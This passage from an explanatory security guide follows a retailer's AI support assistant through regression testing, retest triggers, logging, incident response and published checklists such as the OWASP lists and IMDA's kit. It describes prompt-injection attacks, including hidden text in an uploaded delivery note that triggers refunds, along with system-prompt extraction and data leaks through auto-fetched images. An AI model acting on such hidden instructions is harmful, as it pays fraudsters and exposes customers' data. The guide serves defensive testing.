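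The retailer's regression test would contain the altered note, the unaltered copy, the order's starting state and the question about the delivery date. It would pass if the altered note triggered no payment and the assistant still answered the question correctly when given the unaltered copy. The test could then catch both the return of the old flaw and a fix that makes the assistant too cautious.

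The team should also record whether the model called the refund tool. After the repair, the model may still call it in 6 of 20 runs, with the payment software refusing each time. If a new model calls it in 15 of 20, the retailer still loses no money, but the team knows that the assistant has become easier to manipulate and relies more on the payment software's check alone.

There is little direct evidence for Zhou's framework. Zhou based it on published research, regulators' guidance and experience with one assistant in a clinical research platform. According to the abstract, the paper includes a case study of that assistant, but it gives only examples of how the assistant might fail and no figures for what the tests caught. Zhou acknowledges that the framework still needs evaluation across several organisations and suggests studying its effect on defects and incidents. Even so, storing old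 failures as tests is well established in ordinary software and takes the retailer little effort.

### When to test again

IMDA describes tests before release as a snapshot, because the underlying model can drift and the people using the product can change. It recommends retesting after significant changes, after user feedback and on a schedule. Zhou's triggers for retesting are a new model or supplier, changes to the prompts or to how the product searches documents, and major updates to the documents themselves. The table adapts both lists to the retailer.

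| Trigger | Example at the retailer | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier withdraws the current version | The full functional and abuse suites, then a new search for attacks |
| Changed instructions | The team rewrites the refund rules in the system prompt | Both full suites |
| New tool or data source | The assistant gains the ability to send email | Both full suites, plus tests for new abuse cases |
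| User report | A customer notices a refund they didn't request | An attempt to reproduce it, then a new stored test |
| Set date | Three months have passed since the last review | A small selection from both suites |

IMDA advises rerunning all tests even after a small change to the system prompt. Zhou suggests that a minor edit might need only part of the suite, with full regression and red-team testing reserved for larger changes, such as a new supplier. IMDA's advice suits the retailer better, because the retailer's 1,000 automated conversations take only about five and a half hours overnight. Zhou's approach is more realistic for a medical product whose answers need expert review.

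For new features, IMDA recommends repeating the same tests to see whether the product has become less safe. This isn't enough when the feature adds a new way to do harm. If the assistant can now send email, none of the old tests will check whether someone can use it for phishing. The team has to go back to its map of what the assistant can read, say and do, and write new abuse cases.

IMDA doesn't set a fixed interval for scheduled reviews, because the right one depends on how quickly the subject changes. It suggests a small set of tests as a quick check. A scheduled run can reveal unannounced changes, such as an update to the supplier's model. The review is also a good time to check whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate to the risk, as the NCSC advises, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The retailer might find that most genuine refunds are below £30 and lower the automatic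 limit.

### Logs, reports and an incident plan

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean keeping the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also proposes recording the source of retrieved text and its hash, a short code calculated from the contents. If the retailer links each refund to the conversation and the hash of any uploaded file, the developer can find every account that used the same altered note. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so the developer should search the extracted text too.

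Incident investigators need to be able to trust the logs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any deletion request until a person has reviewed it. According to Turner, the NCSC wants logs from the surrounding systems as well as the agent.

Full logs also contain customers' addresses and complaints, which creates a privacy risk. Zhou recommends testing that the logs hide sensitive details but keep enough information to investigate an incident.

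The six agencies acknowledge that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and that the agents' logs may be long and repetitive. Malicious actions can also look legitimate in a log if a trusted agent carried them out. The retailer could set a few specific alerts for events such as several refused refund calls from one account, the same file from two accounts, or an unusual number of refunds in a day.

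People can report problems that no alert covers. Customers, outside researchers and the retailer's own phone staff need an obvious place to send reports. A named person has to read them and have the authority to get the developer's attention the same day. Cline was warned privately more than five weeks before it acted.

The incident plan should specify who does each of the following:

1. **Stop the harm.** Someone turns off the refund tool, and the chat too if necessary. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately, and that this may mean cutting off network access and the connection to the model, as well as stopping the agent.
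2. **Find out what happened.** The developer saves the logs and looks for other refunds or disclosures that used the same method.
3. **Remove the attacker's access.** The developer replaces any exposed credentials and checks that the old ones no longer work.
4. **Tell the people affected.** If the incident exposed personal data, a manager has to check the legal deadlines. In Britain, a company generally has 72 hours after learning of a reportable breach to notify the regulator.
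5. **Restore the service gradually.** After the repair and both test suites, staff could approve every refund for a week before the retailer allows automatic payments again.

The six agencies recommend testing incident procedures and keeping earlier versions of a system, so the team can return to one that worked. But an earlier version may contain flaws the team has since fixed, so it needs regression tests too.

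Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the NCSC as saying that an agent isn't ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. The retailer can check part of this before launch by asking someone other than the developer to turn off refunds and timing how long it takes.

### Periodic testing or continuous monitoring

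The retailer's red team worked for a week on a frozen copy of the assistant and mostly tested abuses that somebody had already imagined. Customers will use the real assistant every day, and the model, the policies and the fraudsters' methods will change.

Zhang and colleagues argue that companies should treat attacks as a normal operating condition, because no substantial piece of software is free of defects and neither testing nor protective filters can make an application built on a language model immune to attack. They want companies to adapt a practice from computer security called endpoint detection and response, in which a team watches running systems and intervenes when something goes wrong. They see the lack of such monitoring as the main barrier to trustworthy deployment, and one that better models won't remove.

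This position paper supports its proposed system with argument, not a trial. Some of the signals it proposes are also weak. A monitor that looks for suspicious phrases in prompts has the same problem as the filters David C warns about. Alerts, like tests, depend on what somebody thought to look for. A good log has an advantage over a test because an investigator can search it later for an attack that nobody had imagined at the time.

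Monitoring may detect an attack only after the harm has begun, which is the main objection to relying on it. UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* quotes Whitehouse of the NCSC as saying that relying on detection alone after an incident "will not be enough". Whitehouse wants strong safeguards from the outset, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected. Monitoring can sometimes catch an attacker's failed attempts before any harm occurs, but someone who has practised on another shop's assistant may succeed on the first try.

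The retailer can rely more on monitoring when it can undo or absorb the harm. Suppose a new trick wins 20 refunds of £40 a day. The retailer loses £1,600 if an alert leads it to stop the trick after two days, and £24,000 if nobody notices for 30 days. It can survive either loss, but good monitoring keeps the loss much smaller. If the assistant gives a customer's address to a violent former partner, though, an alert a minute later is too late for that customer. The look-up tool has to refuse the request, and the team has to test that it does before anyone uses the assistant.

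## Checklists for assessing a deployed AI feature

The retailer's team wrote its own abuse cases, starting from what it knows about refunds. Several organisations publish lists that any company can use, and comparing the team's cases with these lists will usually reveal something the team missed. The best-known lists come from OWASP, the non-profit community behind the AI Exchange. Others come from NIST, IMDA and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

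People in the field call all these documents frameworks or checklists, but the documents serve four different purposes. The table shows what each kind offers a team worried about hidden text in a delivery note.

| Kind of list | Question it answers | What it offers for the delivery note | Main examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | What could go wrong? | A name for the problem and examples of the damage | OWASP's two Top 10s, MITRE ATLAS |
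| Tests | How can we find out whether it does? | A way to plant an instruction in a file and interpret the result | OWASP's two testing guides, IMDA's Starter Kit |
| Required controls | What should the product have in place? | Requirements on input checks and tool permissions that an auditor can verify | OWASP's verification standard |
| Management duties | Who is responsible, and how do they decide? | A named person who accepts the risk or orders a repair | NIST's generative AI profile, ISO/IEC 42001 |

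A company can complete one kind of checklist and still not know how it would do on the others. It might make someone responsible for the risk of prompt injection, write a policy and hold quarterly meetings without anybody ever testing the feature with a doctored delivery note.

### Ten risks for applications

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* on 3 August. The table gives each risk's new and old rank.

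| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Plain meaning | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend | Hidden text in a delivery note triggers a refund |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes private data | One customer sees another's address |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or independence than its job needs | The look-up tool can open every order |
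| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or component from another company has a flaw, or someone has tampered with it | An outdated program opens customers' PDFs |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or the model itself | Mostly a matter for the model's supplier |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Users can run up huge computing costs or overload the service | An outsider uses the assistant for unrelated work |
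| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A believable wrong answer leads to a bad decision or action | The assistant gives the wrong deadline for returns |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Users discover instructions and other material intended only for the model | A customer extracts the refund rules |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The system that finds documents for the model has flaws | A search returns text from another customer's file |
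| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts whatever the model produces | The chat window loads an outside image automatically |

"LLM07" meant leaks of the system prompt in the 2025 edition and now means misinformation, so a supplier who says it has tested for LLM07 should also say which year's edition it used.

Excessive agency rose further than any other risk except unbounded consumption, which climbed four places from a lower start. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for agents, says expert judgement and the record of incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency. The Cline and Instagram cases support his point. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP advises giving a model fewer tools, making each tool do less and limiting its permissions.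 The retailer does this by restricting the look-up tool to the item, the price and the delivery date.

#### Votes and incidents

OWASP used to rank the risks in its LLM Top 10 by a vote among practitioners. In the 2026 ranking, the vote counts for three-quarters and incident data for one-quarter. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a security vendor, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them.

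Ranked on incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP says this is because companies fight it hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti goes further and concludes from the low count that "the defenses are working", but the count doesn't show that, because vulnerability databases mainly collect flaws that people report in software products. They would miss an undeserved £32 refund whether the retailer's defences were good or bad. Direct tests, such as CAISI's, in which adaptive attackers did far better than fixed ones, are stronger evidence for keeping prompt injection in first place.

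Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incidents. That should worry a team whose assistant acts on its own answers, although functional testing is much of the remedy, since most wrong answers, like Air Canada's, occur without an attacker.

The ranking therefore combines opinion with incomplete records from the whole industry. The retailer can use it to check for subjects it has missed, but the retailer's own scores are a better guide to what to test first.

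#### Wider definitions

The 2026 edition also widened several entries. Unbounded consumption, which used to cover mainly attacks that knock a service offline, now also covers attacks using messages that cost almost nothing to send but trigger a great deal of computing. Suppose an ordinary message costs the retailer 1p and one that triggers very long reasoning costs 50p. A limit of 100 messages a day caps an ordinary account's daily cost at £1, but lets an attacker spend £50 of the retailer's money. Invicti reports that OWASP now asks for limits on spending as well as on the number of requests.

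Hidden context exposure replaces an entry that covered only the system prompt, and also includes tool descriptions, developers' instructions and policy information. *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an SC Media article produced with OWASP, summarises OWASP's advice to assume that users can discover all of it. Developers should keep passwords and other secrets out of it, and shouldn't rely on it alone to control who may do what.

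Improper output handling fell to last place, but it now includes a risk relevant to any chat window. Some programs automatically fetch images or other material that a model's reply refers to, and an attacker can hide private data in the request. As with the employee in the EchoLeak case, the user doesn't have to click on anything.

### Lists for agents and attack techniques

OWASP has a second list for models that act. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the first edition of the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* to 9 December 2025. ReversingLabs (2025) describes its ten risks, which are, in plain words:

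- attackers who change an agent's goal
- misuse of legitimate tools
- abuse of identities and privileges
- compromised components from suppliers
- unexpected execution of code
- false information planted in an agent's memory or context
- insecure messages between agents
- failures that spread from one agent to others
- people's misplaced trust in an agent
- rogue agents

The first list covers a model that is one component of an application, and the second covers a model that can use tools, remember earlier sessions and cause effects elsewhere. The retailer's assistant falls between the two. It works alone, so messages between agents don't matter yet, but its refund tool makes tool misuse an obvious concern. The entry on trust is also useful, because staff who approve refunds may rely on the assistant's summary without opening the file.

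MITRE ATLAS is an online catalogue of techniques that attackers have used, or could use, against AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue for ordinary computer networks. ATLAS groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, such as gaining access or getting data out, and includes case studies and countermeasures. It is mainly useful to a small company as a shared vocabulary. If the retailer reports hidden text in PDFs to a security team that already works with ATT&CK, an ATLAS label will help the team file the report with similar findings.

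Assessors can also use the catalogue to decide what to test. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) proposes automated tests, run during development, to measure how well one of ATLAS's countermeasures works against prompt injection. The countermeasure is a set of guidelines for the model, much like the retailer's system prompt. Testing it makes sense because a countermeasure listed in the catalogue may still fail in a given product.

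### Lists of tests

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), which came out on 23 January of that year, is a plan for a whole exercise. It has four phases:

1. **Model evaluation** looks for weaknesses in the model itself, such as toxic or biased answers.
2. **Implementation evaluation** covers the system prompt, filters and other safeguards around it.
3. **System evaluation** covers the whole application, including its storage and its connections to other software. At the retailer, this is where the order database and payment system come in.
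4. **Runtime, human and agentic evaluation** examines what users or other agents can make the product do while it is running, for example by arguing with it over several messages.

The order of the phases suits a company that trains or chooses models. A company that buys one should spend most of its time on the later phases, because the supplier has already done much of the first phase. OWASP calls the guide an introductory primer, and a small team can get most of the benefit from its two-page quick start. The quick start recommends starting with the most business-critical applications or those that handle sensitive data, identifying the most likely attacks, and testing again after fixes.

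The *AI Testing Guide*, which OWASP (2025) published on 26 November, is more concrete. It contains 32 tests in four layers, and OWASP's project file list shows how the tests are divided among them.

| Layer | Tests | Examples | Use to the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Indirect prompt injection, sensitive data leaks, limits on an agent's behaviour | High |
| Model | 7 | Poisoned training sets, goal alignment | Low, since the supplier trains the model |
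| Infrastructure | 6 | Resource exhaustion, misuse of capabilities, theft of a model during development | Mixed |
| Data | 5 | Exposure of training data, data leaving the system during use | Mixed |

According to Hacker Noob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1*, each test has an objective, a method, guidance on interpreting the response and suggested repairs. OWASP says the aim is "trustworthiness", of which security is only a part, so the tests also cover bias, made-up facts and whether anyone can explain the model's decisions. These are reasonable tests, but a team with one week to look for abuse should leave most of them to another test suite.

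IMDA's Starter Kit (version 1.0, January 2026) is the best of the three on how to choose tests and what to do with the results. It draws on real tests by more than 30 companies and on comments from more than 60. Its method has three steps: identify the relevant risks and set thresholds, test, and assess. Testers first examine the application's output as a user would receive it. They then test the components separately to find out which part failed, particularly if the output is worse than expected.

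The kit sensibly sets no universal standard of safety, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. This means a company can't just say it has "passed" the Starter Kit. The kit is also weaker on tool use. IMDA expects to expand it as agents raise new concerns, but for now the retailer should take its refund tests from another source.

### Required controls and management duties

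OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard* is for auditors, who may check whether a company has the right protection in place rather than whether an attack works, as a tester would. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, on subjects such as input validation, access control, agents and monitoring.

Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for products that face customers, handle personal data or make consequential decisions. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. The retailer's assistant belongs at Level 2, which OWASP recommends as a minimum for most systems in use.

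For example, requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 is to "verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule". The retailer's developer can answer that with a date and a log entry. Regular replacement would limit how long a stolen credential works, which was the problem with Cline's surviving npm token. But a company could meet the requirement and still pay refunds for kettles that arrived safely.

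OWASP also suggests using the standard to evaluate suppliers. A buyer who cites a requirement in a contract should include the standard's version number, because requirement numbers can change between editions. For each requirement, a companion wiki describes the threat, the evidence to collect and any open problems, which will help a team without a security specialist.

NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, applies its general AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI and suggests about 200 actions for dealing with 12 risks. The actions fall under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One action is to red-team a system for resistance to attacks including prompt injection, but many others concern how an organisation is run, including its policies, responsibilities and records. IMDA says its kit is consistent with the "measure" function, so a company that follows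 the kit will already have done some of what the profile suggests.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and a company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it complies. The certificate is evidence that the company has a process for making decisions about AI, but much weaker evidence of how one support assistant will respond to a dishonest customer. Singapore also has a governance framework for agents, which emphasises that people remain accountable for what agents do. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* notes that an update in May 2026 added case studies of companies applying the framework.

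### Which list to use

The effort figures below are rough estimates for the retailer's two testers. The documents' lengths also help explain why few small teams read them from start to finish. The Top 10 for LLM Applications grew from 46 pages to 122 in its latest edition, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*.

| Document | Purpose | Length | Effort | Fit for a small team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
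| Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 | Names the main risks | 122 pages | An hour for the headings, a day for the detail | Very good as a check for gaps |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Names the risks of models that act | Ten entries | An hour or two for the headings | Good if the feature has tools |
| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogues attack techniques | Online database | A few minutes for each finding | Useful for reporting to security staff |
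| GenAI Red Teaming Guide | Plans an exercise | Over 70 pages | An hour for the quick start | Good quick start, too broad as a whole |
| AI Testing Guide | Describes individual tests | 32 tests in about 250 pages | Half a day to choose, several days to test | Good if the team picks five to ten |
| IMDA's Starter Kit | Helps to choose tests and judge results | Just over 100 pages | A day to read | Very good for chatbots, weaker for tools |
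| AI Security Verification Standard | Sets controls that someone can check | 191 requirements | Several days | Good for design reviews and contracts |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Guides management | About 200 actions | Weeks in full | Poor as a whole, but large customers may ask about it |

If the retailer has only one afternoon, it should compare its abuse cases with the ten headings in the 2026 list, then pick a few tests from the *AI Testing Guide* to fill the gaps. A company still choosing a supplier would do better to start with the verification standard.

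### A short selection for the retailer

The team could put together the following list from six of the documents. The third column adapts each item to the retailer.

| Published item | Source | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection (AITG-APP-02) | AI Testing Guide | Uploads a delivery note with a hidden instruction and checks the payment log |
| Sensitive data leak (AITG-APP-03) | AI Testing Guide | Asks for one customer's order from another customer's account |
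| Agentic behaviour limits (AITG-APP-06) | AI Testing Guide | Tries to collect more than £50, first in one refund and then in several |
| Resource exhaustion (AITG-INF-02) | AI Testing Guide | Sends costly messages to the test copy until a spending limit stops them |
| Hidden context exposure (LLM08:2026) | Top 10 for LLM Applications | Reads the system prompt and tool descriptions as if a customer had obtained them |
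| Runtime and human interaction | GenAI Red Teaming Guide | Tells a false story and changes it after each refusal |
| Helpfulness in tests for data leakage | IMDA's Starter Kit | Checks that customers can still see their own orders |
| Replacement of credentials (v1.0-C9.4.3) | AI Security Verification Standard | Finds out when the assistant's key to the payment system last changed |
| Responsibility for switching a system off | NIST's generative AI profile | Names the person who can stop refunds, and times how long it takes |

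The team has already covered most of these under its own names, so the comparison takes little extra work. Hidden context exposure is new, because none of the team's eight abuse cases involves a customer reading the system prompt. Suppose the prompt tells the model to refund any claim under £15 without asking for a photograph. A customer who extracts that instruction will know to keep claims under £15, and the team should assume that someone will eventually extract it.

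The published lists are strongest on attacks that work in much the same way everywhere. The clearest example is hidden text in a file, which is the first risk on the OWASP list and has its own test in the *AI Testing Guide*. A retailer that had never heard of the attack would learn from either document to examine files as well as chat messages.

Now suppose the retailer runs a promotion in which anyone who spends £60 gets a free toaster worth £20. A customer orders two kettles, receives the toaster and tells the assistant that it arrived broken. The assistant looks up the order, finds a price of £20 and sends the customer £20, even though the toaster was free.

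Every item in the table could pass. The message contains no injected instruction, the order belongs to the customer and the refund is well below £50. The payment software could apply all its usual rules correctly and still pay. An imaginative tester might find the problem from a broad heading such as "excessive agency" or "misuse of capabilities", but most people wouldn't think to look at free gifts after reading either one. The colleague who set up the promotion would probably think of it in a minute. The fix is ordinary code that limits a refund to what the customer paid for the item.

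### False assurance

Critics worry that a finished checklist can make a company feel safer than it is. ReversingLabs collected reactions to OWASP's testing guide and to its scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, which rates risks from 0 to 10. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Transformation.dev, complained of "exhaustive laundry lists that no real security team can possibly execute". He argued that scoring dozens of unlikely cases could turn AI security into "theater" while the main danger gets a fraction of the attention it needs.

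Feffer and colleagues made a similar complaint about red-teaming, saying it verges on "security theater" when people offer it as the answer to every risk. The two problems can reinforce each other if a supplier scans only the bare model, sorts the results under ten headings and announces that it has red-teamed its product against the OWASP Top 10.

A tick also doesn't show how many times the testers tried an attack, so the checklist should record the number of attempts next to it. The retailer's altered delivery note triggered a refund in 6 of 20 uploads. At that rate, a tester who uploaded it once would have had a 70% chance of seeing no refund and could have ticked the box for indirect prompt injection.

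Maccherone would replace the long lists with one main rule, that an agent must never have more access than the person it represents. The rule is excellent for the retailer's look-up tool and would prevent the most serious case on its list. Limiting access to orders wouldn't stop the toaster fraud, because the customer is entitled to open that order. If the retailer applied the rule strictly, it would also end automatic refunds, as would David C's similar rule on privileges. The rule deserves to come first, but the retailer would still need tests for lies, hidden text and costly messages.

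Defenders of the lists claim only modest benefits for them. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told ReversingLabs that the 32 tests "give teams something concrete to work with", but warned that anyone who treats them as a checkbox exercise will learn a painful lesson. Rosario Mastrogiacomo of Sphere Technology Solutions said that organisations, and sometimes teams within them, use their own definitions and methods, and that a common baseline helps engineers, auditors and regulators understand one another. Both men work for security companies, but Mastrogiacomo's point about language is hard to dispute because even "red-teaming" has several meanings in the field.

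The incident record doesn't settle the argument, because the ten headings are broad enough to fit almost any failure in hindsight. Nearly every case since 2022 fits at least one: EchoLeak under prompt injection, Cline under excessive agency and Air Canada under misinformation. To prevent the Instagram thefts, someone had to ask whether the email address belonged to the account, and the heading "excessive agency" doesn't include that question.

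The critics are right about what happens when a company stops at the list, though many companies haven't reached it, as its defenders say. The order of work matters because a team that reads the ten headings first may think only of abuses that fit them. If the team writes its own cases first, as the retailer did, the published list can add to them without narrowing the search.

### What the law requires

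OWASP's lists, NIST's profile and IMDA's kit are all voluntary, and no general law in Britain or the EU obliges a shop to red-team its support assistant. The closest requirement is in the GDPR. Both the British and EU versions require companies to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, including regular testing of that security where appropriate. This duty clearly covers an assistant that can open customers' orders. The law doesn't specify which tests to use, but a retailer that had never checked whether one customer could see another's address would have a weak defence after a leak.

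The EU AI Act sets different duties for different uses of AI. The retailer is British, so the Act matters to it mainly if it offers the assistant to customers in the EU. A recent amendment changed several of the Act's dates. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and warns companies not to mistake it for a general pause.

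| Date | What applies | Effect on the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for suppliers of general-purpose models, including adversarial testing of those that pose systemic risks | Indirect, through its supplier |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | Applies to a chatbot for EU customers, unless the fact is obvious |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit assessment | None for the present assistant |
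| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | None |

The two later dates come from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, which explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the high-risk rules applied. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* points out that the chatbot duty was not postponed, so it is already in force.

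The high-risk rules would in effect require companies to test for abuse. They cover risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems and make them resistant to outsiders who try to alter their use or output by exploiting weaknesses. A company could hardly demonstrate that resistance without attacking the system. Answering questions about kettles isn't a high-risk use, but if the retailer let its assistant decide which customers could pay by instalments, the assistant would be assessing their credit and the retailer should prepare for December 2027. A completed OWASP list could be useful evidence of compliance, but it wouldn't prove it by itself.

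### What customers and suppliers require

A contract can require testing even where the law doesn't. OWASP's red-teaming guide cites Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, under which Microsoft defends customers against certain copyright claims over what its AI products generate. According to a description quoted in the guide, the terms require start-ups to red-team for security, adversarial scenarios, copyright problems and content abuse. A company that skipped these tests could lose that protection. The guide dates from January 2025, so anyone relying on the commitment should check the current terms.

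Business customers may also send a security questionnaire before they buy. Balonis considers the testing guide's links to the EU AI Act and NIST's framework "genuinely useful" for answering such questionnaires. A start-up such as CREX, which sells emissions software to hotels, will very likely receive one, but the retailer may never do so because it sells kettles to the public.

A common question is whether the product "complies with the OWASP Top 10". This has no good yes-or-no answer because the Top 10 is a list of risks with no pass mark. CREX could reply with the edition it used, the tests it ran for each relevant risk, the product version it tested, and any failures it hasn't yet fixed. If a hotel wants enforceable requirements, the two companies can write specific ones from the verification standard into the contract, with their version numbers.
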